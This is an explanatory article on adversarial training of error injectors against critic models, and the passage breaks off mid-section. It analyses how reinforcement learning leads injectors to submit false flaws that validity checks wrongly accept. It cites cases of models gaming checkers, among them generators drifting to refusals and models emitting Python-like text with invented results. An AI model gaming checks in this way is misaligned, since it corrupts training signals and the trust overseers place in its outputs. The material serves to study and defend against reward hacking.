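# How error injectors game the check that an inserted flaw is genuine

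## The game between an error injector and a critic, and the check between them

In AI research, a critic is a model that reads a piece of work, such as a program or a worked solution to a math problem, and points out the errors in it. Developers want critics because people struggle to check everything that language models now write. Training a critic requires many pieces of faulty work and a record of what is wrong with each. One way to get both is to have a model, called the injector, insert errors into correct work.

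In several recent systems, the two models train against each other by reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's attempts and makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. The critic is rewarded for finding the inserted error, and the injector is rewarded when the critic misses it. A validity check has to confirm that the edit made the work wrong, because otherwise the injector could leave the work unchanged and earn reward when the critic correctly found nothing. The check may run tests, compare answers, or ask a model or a person, and every version makes mistakes. Training tends to lead the injector to edits that the check wrongly accepts, which earn reward without being errors.

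### Why critics train on inserted errors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who train a critic for single steps of mathematical reasoning in *SPC*, point out that labeling a strong model's natural mistakes takes experts, and that the labels go out of date as soon as newer models make different mistakes. Whoever inserts an error already knows where it is. Sometimes a short script can insert the errors. The code task in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) starts from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python exercises. A program changes each reference solution in one place, for instance by swapping a comparison or shifting a constant by one, and keeps the altered copy only if that copy fails at least one hidden test while the original passes them all. This produced 7,358 bugs without manual labeling.

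The best-known early case of error injection for language-model critics used people as injectors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers to train CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for code. The contractor described each bug as if they had caught it in code review, and had to confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce that rule, but it still made the bugs subtler. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used the rankings to train CriticGPT.

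The written description of the bug let raters tell whether a critique had caught it, and raters agreed with one another more when they had a description. Critics trained only on critiques of unaltered code did far worse on both natural and inserted bugs. The person who inserted the bug also vouched for it, with no separate validity check.

The drawback is that inserted errors differ from the errors models make. McAleese and colleagues concede that their inserted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average than natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in chains of reasoning and trained models, by imitation, to notice and correct them. The models hardly got better at correcting themselves, even where the planted mistakes covered the real ones well. That experiment tested self-correction,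 with no separate critic and no reinforcement learning, so it is more a warning about inserted errors than a refutation of critics that train on them.

### From hired people to a trained injector

McAleese and colleagues left the training of models to insert bugs for future work. Another OpenAI paper from the same summer, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), came close to doing it. To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a large "prover" model on grade-school mathematics, sometimes in a helpful role and sometimes in a "sneaky" one, together with a much smaller verifier that scored how convincing each solution was. The sneaky prover earned its reward for solutions that were both convincing and wrong. A program determined whether a solution was wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one.

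The sneaky solutions were full of blunders in early rounds, but later ones tended to contain a small, local slip in otherwise sound text. Contractors working under time pressure also got worse at judging them, although the paper notes that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. It suggests using the sneaky prover to tamper with work for critics to train on. The main difference from an injector is that the sneaky prover writes a whole wrong solution, while an injector edits a correct one.

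The injector is trained because a fixed source of errors becomes less useful for training the critic. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that detectors of hallucinations, meaning claims that a source document does not support, soon stop improving when they learn from a fixed generator, because its fabricated claims become too easy. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the same complaint about fixed mathematical errors, which tend to follow a few shallow patterns. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in code. With the bug generator frozen, a repair model fixed more and more of its bugs over training. With the repair model frozen and the generator still training, the share of repaired bugs fell.

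The most direct evidence on whether an adapting injector also produces a better critic comes from Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*. Their injector hides security weaknesses in changes to real web applications, and their critic reviews the changes. They tested the critic on four applications kept out of training and scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on flawed and on clean changes, where guessing gives 50%. The critic scored 59.3% before adversarial training, 60.8% after training against a frozen injector, and 64.8% after training against one that kept learning, so most of the gain depended on the injector's learning.

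Other results are less favourable. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, joint training beat a frozen generator by only 1.2 percentage points, and the generator drifted towards unrealistic bugs. (The frozen-generator baseline had some realistic bugs mixed into its training, which joint training lacked.) In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the critic with a solver, a model that has to repair the damaged program. Training the solver on stored bugs from earlier runs worked less well than training both roles together. Yet performance barely dropped when they ignored the solver's results and rewarded the injector only for passing the validity check. A fresh supply of errors seems to help, but it is less clear how much the injector needs to be rewarded for difficulty.

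### One round of training

In Chen and colleagues' system, the error injector and the critic start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

1. A language model solves a mathematics problem step by step. From a solution that reached the right answer, the procedure picks one step at random.
2. The injector, which the paper calls the "sneaky generator", chooses one of five types of error and rewrites the step accordingly.
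3. The validity check has the same solver finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The edit counts as an error only if at least 75% of the attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the altered step.
4. The critic receives the problem, the earlier steps and the altered step. It writes a short analysis that ends in a verdict on whether the step is correct.
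5. If the critic catches the error, it earns +1 and the injector −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are the other way round. An edit that fails the check never reaches the critic, and the injector takes a negative reward for it.

The critic's training also includes correct steps, because a critic trained only on damaged work could score perfectly by always reporting an error. Pahwa and colleagues' injector writes harmless changes as well as harmful ones, so the critic cannot succeed just by recognising machine-written edits.

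After one round, the critic trained by Chen and colleagues improved from 70.8% to 76.8% on ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-annotated reasoning steps. In the second round, the newly trained injector fooled the newly trained critic only 13.2% of the time, and when the team added data from those lopsided games, the critic's score fell to 72.0%. They then paired the injector with the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and the resulting critic reached 77.7%.

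The check also shaped the injector. The share of its edits that made the solver fail rose from 21.5% at the start to 33.6% by the end. When the team left edits that failed the check out of the injector's training, the share dropped to 12.1%, apparently because an injector that isn't penalized for such edits keeps making them.

Other systems keep this sequence but change the rewards. When a solver replaces the critic, the injector's reward usually depends on the solve rate, which is the share of the solver's attempts that repair the flaw.

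### Four edits to one function

A small example makes it easier to see what a check has to decide. The task reads: "Given a list of numbers and a number n, return how many values in the list are at most n." This solution is correct:

```python
def count_at_most(values, n):
    return sum(1 for x in values if x <= n)
```

For the list 2, 5, 5, 8 and n = 5, it returns 3. Suppose the injector proposes four edits.

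- Edit A replaces `x <= n` with `x < n`. The function now returns 1 for the same list. This is a genuine flaw: it makes the work wrong under the task as stated, and anyone can show that it does.
- Edit B replaces the condition with `not x > n`. For ordinary numbers "not greater than" and "at most" mean the same, and the function still returns 3. The exception is NaN ("not a number"), a special value that stands for undefined results such as infinity minus infinity. Any greater-or-less comparison with NaN comes out false, so the original leaves NaN out of the count and Edit B includes it. If the task does not allow NaN in its lists, Edit B is an equivalent edit, a change to the program's text that leaves its behaviour the same on every allowed input.
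- Edit C counts distinct values only, and returns 2. Many readers would call that wrong. But "how many values" can also mean how many different values, and on that reading the original is the faulty one.
- Edit D returns the right count three times in four and otherwise, at random, a wrong one. Anyone who reads the code can see the defect. A check that runs it once, though, will probably see nothing, and a failure that does turn up may be gone on the next run.

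A false flaw is an edit that the injector presents as an error although it is harmless, ambiguous or impossible to confirm. Edit B is harmless as long as the lists contain no NaN, and Edit C is ambiguous. Edit D is a borderline case because the defect is real, but whether a check can confirm it depends on how the check runs the code.

### When the check errs

A check can fail in two directions. It can pass a false flaw, which is a false acceptance, or throw out a genuine one, which is a false rejection. Edit A would suffer a false rejection if no list in the tests happened to contain n itself. With the rewards of Chen and colleagues, and a task that does not allow NaN, the players earn the following:

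| Edit | Check's ruling | Injector earns | Critic earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (genuine) | Passes | −1 if the critic reports an error, +1 if it does not | +1 for reporting the error, −1 for missing it |
| A (genuine) | Rejects (false rejection) | −1 | Nothing; it never sees the edit |
| B (harmless) | Passes (false acceptance) | −1 if the critic reports an error, +1 if it does not | +1 for the wrong verdict, −1 for the right one |
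| B (harmless) | Rejects | −1 | Nothing; it never sees the edit |

A false rejection denies the injector its reward for doing exactly what it should, and steers it away from errors of that kind. A false acceptance is worse, because the critic loses a point for correctly finding nothing wrong with Edit B. A more skilful critic doesn't prevent this, because the more reliably it recognises Edit B as harmless, the more reliably the injector is rewarded.

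The false acceptance rate is the share of false flaws that the check passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine flaws that it rejects. For 600 code changes, Pahwa and colleagues compared a static verdict, which does not run the code, with an actual attempt to exploit the weakness. The static verdict flagged 18.3% of the changes that no exploit could trigger and missed 4.6% of those that an exploit could. If the exploit is the standard of truth, the static check has a false acceptance rate of 18.3% and a false rejection rate of 4.6%.

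The share of false flaws among the edits that pass the check depends on what the injector writes as well as on the check's error rates. For example, a check might accept 20% of false flaws and reject 10% of genuine ones. If 40 of every 100 edits are false flaws, the check passes 8 of them along with 54 genuine flaws, so about 13% of the flaws the critic is supposed to find are false. If the injector shifts until 80 of every 100 edits are false flaws, the same check passes 16 of them along with 18 genuine flaws, and the share rises to 47%.

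### Gaming without intent

Saying that an injector "games" the check means only that reward selects for edits that exploit the check's mistakes. Suppose an injector mostly writes edits like A and occasionally, by accident, writes one like B. The check passes B, the critic rightly finds nothing, and B scores above the average of its batch. The training update makes such edits slightly more likely, so the next batch contains a few more of them. This process doesn't require the injector to have a plan, a representation of the check, or any sign that B is harmless.

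Yang and colleagues describe this process in their hallucination generator, which was meant to write answers that the source document did not support. The detector read each answer ten times, and the generator's reward was one minus the share of readings that flagged the answer, or zero if none did. With that reward alone, the generator often wrote faithful answers instead. The detector correctly flagged few of these, but a faithful answer flagged by mistake in one reading out of ten received 0.9, the highest possible reward. Each such answer then entered the detector's training data with the label "hallucinated". The team added a check that tested, among other things, whether the correct answer was absent. The generator then shifted to refusals and empty replies, which also lack the correct answer, and the team had to penalize those separately.

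## When a false flaw pays better than a real one

Whether false flaws spread during training depends on how their chance of winning compares with that of genuine flaws. Four rates determine both chances. The check accepts genuine flaws at rate *a* (one minus the false rejection rate) and false ones at rate *f* (the false acceptance rate). Of the edits that reach it, the critic flags genuine flaws at rate *c* and false ones at rate *d*.

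To win, an edit has to pass the check and then escape the critic. A genuine flaw does both with probability *a*(1 − *c*), and a false flaw with probability *f*(1 − *d*). False flaws win more often whenever

*f*(1 − *d*) > *a*(1 − *c*).

Chen and colleagues give the injector a reward of +1 for a win and −1 otherwise, whether the check rejected the edit or the critic caught it. The expected reward is therefore twice the chance of winning, minus one, so the same inequality determines which kind of edit has the higher expected reward.

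As the critic improves, false flaws can become more likely to win than genuine ones, even if the check's accuracy stays the same. Suppose the check accepts 90% of genuine flaws and 20% of false ones, and the injector wins when the check accepts a flaw that the critic doesn't flag. Against a critic that flags 50% of genuine flaws and 10% of false ones, a genuine flaw wins 45% of the time and a false one 18%. If the critic improves to flag 90% of genuine flaws and 5% of false ones, a genuine flaw wins 9% of the time and a false one 19%.

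A better critic favors false flaws over real ones, because catching more real errors shrinks the right side of the inequality and raising fewer false alarms enlarges the left. Solving the inequality for *f* shows that the injector does better with false flaws once the false acceptance rate exceeds *a*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *d*). For a perfect critic that threshold is zero, so a check with any false acceptances is worth exploiting.

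### The threshold in one trained pair

SPC, the system of Chen and colleagues, shows roughly how large the threshold can be. The injector's 13.2% success rate against the updated critic covers only edits that had already passed the check, so it corresponds to 1 − *c*. If the check accepts every genuine flaw and the critic never flags a false one (*a* = 1, *d* = 0), false flaws are rewarded more often than real ones once the check accepts more than 13.2% of them. Chen and colleagues went back to the older critic, which raised this threshold to 32.5%.

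The threshold depends heavily on both assumptions. A check that rejects half of all genuine flaws would halve it, to 6.6%, because the injector would lose half of its wins from genuine flaws before the critic sees them. False alarms by the critic raise the threshold. On PRM800K, a collection of reasoning steps with human labels, the first-round critic accepted only 59.4% of the correct steps. If it rejected harmless edits at the same rate, *d* was about 0.41 and the threshold about 22%. False alarms are a defect in a critic, though, and the second-round critic raised fewer, accepting 74.8% of the correct steps. These thresholds are the rates at which gaming would become worthwhile, not estimates of how often SPC's check errs.

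### How false flaws pile up among the wins

False flaws can make up a large share of the injector's wins even when they are a small share of its proposals and of the flaws that pass the check. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of the injector's proposals are false flaws, that the check accepts 10% of those and all genuine flaws, and that the critic flags 5% of the false flaws it sees. Of 10,000 proposals, 1,000 are false, 100 of those pass, and 95 win. All 9,000 genuine flaws pass, and the number that win depends on how many the critic flags.

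| Genuine flaws the critic misses | Genuine wins | False wins | False share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 4,500 | 95 | 2% |
| One in five | 1,800 | 95 | 5% |
| One in ten | 900 | 95 | 10% |
| One in twenty | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| One in a hundred | 90 | 95 | 51% |

In every row, false flaws make up 1.1% of the edits that pass the check. A developer who audited a random sample of passed edits would see almost nothing wrong, even in the last row, and would do better to audit the edits that the critic missed.

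The 10% row is almost exactly at the threshold, where false flaws make up the same proportion of the wins as of the proposals, so rewarding wins doesn't change the mixture. Below that row, the wins contain a higher proportion of false flaws than the injector's proposals did, and each update shifts its output further towards them. In SPC, for example, Chen and colleagues train the injector on equal parts of winning edits, edits that failed the check, and edits that the critic caught. Wins make up a third of the data however rare they are, so a stronger critic changes which edits are in that third but doesn't reduce its weight in training.

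A similar shift appeared years before anyone trained injectors for language-model critics. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowd workers to fool a model that judged whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. A worker received a passage and a target label and wrote a sentence to fit. When the model chose a different label, the worker had apparently fooled it, and other people then checked whether the target label was correct.

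In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of examples, and the checkers confirmed the writer on 18.3% of all examples. Against a stronger model in the second round, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%, and in the third they were 17.5% and 8.6%. The share of apparent wins that the checkers did not confirm rose from 38% to 51% and stayed there, because confirmed wins fell by more than half between the first two rounds while unconfirmed wins fell by a quarter.

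The writers had little reason to mislabel anything, because the bonus went only to confirmed examples. Genuine wins seem to have fallen faster than doubtful ones because the model got better. But the comparison is imperfect, because writers had ten tries per passage from the second round on, up from five, and some unconfirmed examples surely reflect honest disagreement about a label.

### What training does with the difference

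So far this is bookkeeping for a single moment. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens over time when a model trains on rewards from an unreliable checker. They consider a common kind of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at one task and each reward counts relative to the group's average. Let *p* be the share of bad outputs. It changes at the rate

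−*η* · (*J*/*σ*) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate, *σ* is the spread of the rewards, and *J* is the rate at which good outputs earn reward minus the rate at which bad ones do. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the outcome. If it is positive, bad outputs die out, and the checker's errors only slow this down. If it is negative, they take over. In tests on Python exercises with artificially corrupted rewards, a 3-billion-parameter model improved when *J* was above zero and got worse when it was below.

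For an injector, the good outputs are genuine flaws, the bad ones are false flaws, and *J* is *a*(1 − *c*) − *f*(1 − *d*). In the setting of Rad and colleagues, *J* turns negative only if the checker is worse than chance, which is unlikely to happen by accident. For an injector, *J* can turn negative even when the check is far better than chance, because a good critic removes most of the reward for genuine flaws. In the first example of this section, *J* fell from 0.27 to −0.10 only because the critic improved.

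Dividing by the spread strengthens this effect, because it gives rare wins more weight and a strong critic makes wins rare. If one edit in a group of eight wins, the update pushes towards it about 2.6 times as hard as it would if four had won.

Rad and colleagues point out limits to their formula. The error rates can drift as the model and its checker change together, so the equation gives only the direction of change at a given moment. A behaviour that the model never produces also cannot grow, because there is nothing to reward. An injector has to write at least the occasional false flaw before training can make them more common.

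The drift in the error rates matters most, because *f* is an average over the false flaws the injector currently writes. Suppose the injector starts by writing ten kinds of false flaw equally often, and nine never pass the check while the tenth always does. An audit before training would put *f* at 10%. Only the tenth kind earns reward, so training makes the injector write it more often in place of the others, and *f* climbs towards 100%.

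Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums of long decimal numbers, using a checker that wrongly accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and progress stalled. When the checker accepted wrong answers within that distance on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse. A checker that accepted anything containing the word "python" did the most damage. The models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

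An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the error rate that will emerge during training. Egashira and colleagues did see some exploits fade. Patterns that were rare at the start and accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear, because correct answers still received more reward. They also tried switching to a perfect checker at intervals. Using it at one step in ten rescued most of the stalled runs, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct work.

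*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models on the approval of a model judge that had no reference answers. Nobody planted errors in the models' answers. Before training, an untrained copy of the judge accepted 65%, 44% and 60% of the wrong answers from models of three sizes. After one round of training, it accepted 89%, 93% and 89%. Because the copy had not changed, the increase must have come from changes in the answers. Difficulty alone can also weaken a check. In Tencent's R-Zero, one model writes problems for another, and the second model's majority answer serves as the answer key. VentureBeat reported that the true accuracy of those keys fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the problems got harder.

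*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. Zhang trained small code models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on the MBPP exercises with their original tests, about three per exercise, which let some wrong programs pass. Over 400 training steps, the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat in two model families and declined in the third. Training with about a hundred tests per exercise instead improved the main model's pass rate on new exercises by only 0.2 percentage points. The models already wrote the same wrong programs before this training, so the reward seems to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

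This fits the formula, since a test suite whose only fault is passing some wrong programs still rewards correct programs more often than wrong ones, and *J* stays positive. But nothing in Zhang's experiment reduces the reward for correct work as training goes on, whereas a critic reduces the reward for genuine flaws as it learns to catch them. The result is reassuring about the early part of an injector's training, when the critic still misses a lot, but it is much weaker evidence about the later part.

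Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and noted which passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The results predicted quite well where wrong rewards would fall during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). Developers could sample an injector's edits the same way before training it. Given what Egashira and colleagues found, they would probably have to repeat the sampling as the injector changed.

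### Three reward rules and what they invite

The inequality is based on the assumption that failing the check carries the same penalty as losing to the critic, but other systems are designed differently. In Self-play SWE-RL (Wei and colleagues), the reward depends on the solver's solve rate *s*. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model, a fixed "teacher" that attempts the same repairs as the solver in training. Its injector earns 1 for a bug that is useful as training material, meaning either that the solver failed every attempt while the teacher succeeded in at least half, or that the solver had mixed results and the teacher did better.

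| Outcome for the injector's edit | SPC | Self-play SWE-RL | SWE-growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program no longer runs at all | −1 (the altered step fails the check) | −1 | −1 |
| The edit breaks the rules for edits | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| The edit is well formed but the check finds no error | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| It passes, and the opponent always catches or repairs it | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| It passes, and the solver repairs it sometimes | Does not arise | 1 − 1.8*s* | 1 if the teacher does better, otherwise 0 |
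| It passes, and the opponent never catches or repairs it | +1 | −0.8 | 1 if the teacher succeeds at least half the time, otherwise 0 |

SPC encourages the injector to gamble on doubtful edits. Against a strong critic, the injector will probably lose with almost any genuine flaw, and the penalty for an edit the check rejects is no larger than the penalty for a genuine flaw the critic catches. The obvious fix is to penalize rejected edits more heavily. At the 13.2% win rate, with *a* = 1 and *d* = 0 as before, a genuine flaw earns −0.74 on average. If the penalty for rejection were 2 instead of 1, a false flaw would earn more than that only if the check accepted more than 42% of false flaws, up from 13.2%. If there were no penalty for rejection, a false flaw would be the better choice even if the check rejected every one, because it would still earn 0.

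Doubling the penalty for rejected flaws also doubles it for any genuine flaws that the check wrongly rejects. The flaws most at risk are presumably the subtle ones, whose effects a check can easily miss, so the injector would shift towards blatant errors that are sure to pass.

Self-play SWE-RL does not reward an edit that the solver never repairs, which rules out false flaws that leave the solver no chance. With eight repair attempts per bug, the reward is highest, at about 0.78, when exactly one attempt succeeds, and it turns negative once five succeed. This still favours any edit that the solver seems to repair occasionally, whatever the reason. A test failure that comes and goes by itself can fit that pattern.

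Wei and colleagues score a valid bug of the wrong difficulty at −0.8 and a rejected edit at −1, so that the injector still learns something from the valid bug. A rejected edit therefore scores only 0.2 lower than a valid bug that the solver always repairs. Suppose the solver always repairs every genuine bug the injector can write. A false flaw that appears to be repaired once in eight attempts then scores higher on average once the check accepts a little over 11% of such flaws. This threshold is close to the SPC figure, although the rule looks quite different.

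SWE-growth is lenient towards harmless edits. An edit that leaves every test passing scores 0, the same as a genuine bug that is useless for training. Such bugs are common. In one set of generated tasks, 60% met one of the two conditions for reward, which leaves 40% with the same score as harmless edits. An injector that often breaks the whole program also gains as much by learning to write harmless edits (from −1 to 0) as it would by turning harmless edits into useful bugs (from 0 to 1), and the first is surely easier to learn. However, the leniency avoids penalizing the injector for gaps in the tests, since a real bug that the tests miss also scores 0.

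The requirement that the teacher succeed is the strongest safeguard in any of the three rules. A false flaw that slips through earns nothing unless the teacher can make the tests pass again, and does so more reliably than the solver. As expected, the teacher repaired more of the bugs from an injector trained under this rule, fixing 60.0% of them in all four attempts, against 39.1% for a frozen injector. But the share that the solver repaired every time also rose, from 8.7% to 24.0%, and those bugs earn no reward. Liang and colleagues don't count false flaws separately, so we can only infer the safeguard's effect on gaming from the rule.

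### What happens when part of the reward goes missing

Two experiments each removed one half of the injector's incentive. In one, Chen and colleagues trained the injector without the penalty for failing the check. It then passed only 12.1% of the time, compared with 21.5% before any training and 33.6% after normal training. The edits that did pass fooled the original version of the critic 19.6% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the untrained injector and 30.3% after normal training.

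Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all proposals that would win against that original critic: 4.4% for the untrained injector, 10.2% after normal training, and 2.4% after training without the penalty. Training only on wins and losses against the critic left the injector worse at producing winning proposals than it was before training. The check's rejections evidently provide much of the useful training signal, which is a reason to repair a faulty check rather than drop it. However, the check itself determines which flaws pass, so the rise in the pass rate from 21.5% to 33.6% with normal training would look the same if some of the additional passes were false flaws.

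Wei and colleagues removed the half of the injector's reward that depended on the solver, leaving +1 for passing the check and −1 for failing it, and repair performance barely fell. They suspect that a solve rate from a handful of attempts is too noisy and provides too little information to teach an injector what makes a bug suitably hard. They add that bugs of the wrong difficulty waste effort but do no harm. The injector and the solver are also the same model under different instructions, so the injector keeps changing as the solver learns, regardless of its own reward.

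If the injector is rewarded only for passing the check, a false flaw earns a higher reward than a genuine one only when *f* exceeds *a*, meaning that the check accepts false flaws more readily than real ones. The critic's skill does not affect this comparison, so a small error in the check no longer becomes worth exploiting as the critic improves. However, this reward favours whatever edits pass most easily, and these can be poor. In a separate comparison of instructions, Wei and colleagues found that an injector told simply to introduce a bug fell back on superficial one-line changes, and the solver learned less from them than from larger deletions.

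The result leaves open whether difficulty rewards are useful for critics. The opponent was a solver, which could use tests to check whether a repair worked. The experiment measured the solver's repair score, which had a standard error of about two percentage points on one of the two benchmarks. Neither version of the experiment counted the false bugs.

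## Checking an edit by running tests, and edits that change nothing

When the work is a program, the usual validity check runs tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected result. The check accepts an edit if at least one test that passes on the original program fails on the edited one.

Suppose the only test of `count_at_most` uses the list 2, 5, 5, 8 and n = 5. Edit A, which replaces "at most" with "less than", fails the test, so the check correctly accepts the edit. Edit B, which replaces "at most" with "not greater than", passes the test, so the check correctly rejects the edit.

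With different tests, the check could misjudge both edits. It rejects Edit A if no test list contains n, and it accepts Edit B if a test list contains NaN, even when the task rules out NaN.

### What a failing test proves

A failing test proves that the edit changed what the program does on one input, provided the test gives the same result every time. The change may still not be an error, because the test may check for something the task doesn't require. Developers often write tests that record whatever the program currently does, including details like the order of a list or the wording of an error message.

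Even real bug fixes can leave the expected behaviour unclear. *SWE-sweep* (2026) collects bugs from real software projects, each with a fix and tests. It calls a bug discoverable only if a reader could infer the expected behaviour from the repository alone, for example from its documentation, its tests or well-defined mathematics. This filter removed 40% of the candidates. The standard is strict, since the original developers also had a bug report. But a critic that reads only the code has no bug report either, so it can't be expected to report a violation of an unwritten rule.

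A test can also rely on conditions outside the task. *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that changed `len(unknown) == 0` to `len(unknown) <= 0`. A length is never negative, so the program behaves as before. A test could still expose the edit by replacing Python's built-in `len` with a version that returns negative numbers. Another edit raised the limit on how many times the program could split a text from one to two, although the program uses only the first piece. A test could expose this edit by supplying a special string object that raises an error unless the limit is exactly 1.

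Both tests pass on the original and fail on the edit, so both satisfy the rule. An injector allowed to write its own tests could get many harmless edits accepted this way.

Unstable tests are also a problem because they can pass before an edit and fail after it by chance. Straubinger and colleagues ran every generated test suite a hundred times on the unmodified program and removed the tests that failed.

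### Seven checks against empty edits and padding

Self-play SWE-RL (Wei and colleagues) applies the pass-to-fail rule to whole repositories. The injector has to find the tests itself and work out how to run them. It then submits five files: a patch that introduces the bug, a script that runs the tests, a list of test files, a parser that turns the output into a pass or fail for each test, and a second patch that deletes or weakens tests so they no longer reveal the bug. The solver later receives this second patch in reverse, as a description of what the code should do.

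The system runs seven checks on each submission. The last column of the table gives the trick that each requirement seems to rule out.

| Check, in order | Requirement | Trick it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Test files | Every listed test file exists in the original repository, and the list covers every file that the weakening patch touches | Writing a new test file to fit a harmless edit, or weakening tests that the system would not restore before grading |
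| Parser | The parser reliably produces a result for each test | Submitting output that hides which tests failed |
| Test script | On the original code, more than a minimum number of tests pass | Presenting tests that already failed as evidence of a bug, or picking an almost empty suite |
| Scope | The bug patch changes at least a minimum number of files | Making one small change in one file |
| Bug validity | At least a minimum number of tests that passed before now fail | Changing only comments, formatting or equivalent code |
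| Test weakening | Some of the failing tests pass once the weakening patch is in place | Submitting a weakening patch that does nothing and tells the solver nothing about the bug |
| Inverse mutation testing | For each changed file, restoring that file alone makes at least one failing test pass | Padding the bug patch with harmless changes to extra files |

The bug-validity check is the pass-to-fail rule itself, and most of the other checks stop the injector from satisfying it too easily. The scope check, however, creates an incentive to pad the edit, because an injector that has to change three files could break one and make harmless rewrites like Edit B in the other two.

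Inverse mutation testing is meant to catch edits that change nothing. The system starts from the fully damaged program, restores one changed file, and runs the original tests. If every failing test still fails, that file contributed nothing and the whole submission is invalid. Otherwise the system returns to the fully damaged program and tries the next file. The name comes from mutation testing, in which developers make small changes to a program to check whether its tests detect them. Inverse mutation testing takes the tests as given and uses them to check whether the changes matter.

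The procedure checks edits file by file, so a harmless rewrite passes if it is in the same file as a real bug. That hardly matters to a solver, but a critic that has to point to the faulty line could be rewarded for pointing to the wrong one. The procedure also rejects some genuine bugs. If a patch breaks two functions in different files and every failing test needs both, restoring either file alone leaves all the tests failing, so the check treats both files as padding.

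Checking an edit this way also takes time. A patch across five files needs at least eight test runs: one on the original program, one on the damaged program, one with the weakened tests, and one for each restored file. The injector's instructions limit a test run to 90 seconds, so eight runs could take up to twelve minutes.

None of the seven checks determines whether the failing tests describe required behaviour. An injector could look for existing tests that compare the exact wording of error messages, change the wording in enough files, and pass every check. The solver could repair such a "bug" because the reversed test patch contains the expected wording. A critic that sees only the code would have little reason to report the change.

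### Letting a real issue choose the tests

The injector in SWE-growth has fewer choices. Liang and colleagues start from real issues that developers have resolved, each with a fix and a set of target tests for the relevant behaviour. The injector receives the repaired code and the issue, and writes only a patch to the production code.

The check has three stages, each of which depends on the one before:

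1. *Executability*: the clean repository and its tests run, and the target tests pass.
2. *Validity*: the injector's patch applies and obeys the rules for edits.
3. *Target failure*: the target tests now fail.

A set of designated non-target tests must also keep passing. This blocks the crude strategy of breaking something that the whole program depends on. Wei and colleagues rely mostly on the injector's instructions, rather than their seven checks, to prevent that. Because the tests belong to the issue, the injector also can't look for one whose result happens to change after a harmless edit.

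The three stages don't include a file-by-file reversal, so padding could get through unless the rules for edits exclude it. Another drawback is that the requirement on non-target tests rejects genuine bugs that happen to affect neighbouring features. SWE-growth seems better protected against irrelevant test failures, while Self-play SWE-RL seems better protected against irrelevant changes to the code.

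### Why no procedure finds every equivalent edit

Software engineers have struggled with edits like Edit B for decades. In mutation testing, they call an altered program a mutant, and a test "kills" the mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the altered one. An equivalent mutant behaves the same as the original, so no test can kill it, and a tester may waste hours trying.

In their review *Overcoming the Equivalent Mutant Problem*, Madeyski, Orzeszyna and colleagues (2013) note that deciding whether two programs are equivalent is undecidable, meaning no procedure can give the right answer for every pair. In the standard argument, the original program takes a number k and always returns 0. The edited version runs some other program P for k steps and returns 1 if P has finished by then and 0 otherwise. The two versions are equivalent exactly when P never finishes. A procedure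 that recognised every equivalent edit could therefore tell, for any program, whether it ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve.

Most individual edits are much easier than that. Still, the best detection method Madeyski and colleagues found caught only 47.63% of equivalent mutants. They also cite an estimate that a person needs about 15 minutes to judge one mutant, so a thousand doubtful edits would take 250 hours.

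The pass-to-fail rule avoids the problem by requiring a specific input on which the two programs differ. If the tests are stable and stay within the task, an equivalent edit can never pass the check. This makes running tests a better defence against harmless edits than trying to recognise them by reading. However, the check also rejects every genuine flaw for which it lacks such an input.

The share of rejected edits that are harmless depends on how the edits were made. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 4% to 39% for the share of mutants in real-world software that don't change the program's behavior. A developer can't use so wide a range to judge whether an edit that survives the tests is probably harmless.

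### Can a language model recognise an equivalent edit?

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model inserts privacy bugs into Android code and then writes tests that catch them. The system looks for bugs that the existing tests miss, so it needs a way to tell real bugs from equivalent edits, which pass those tests because they don't change the program's behavior.

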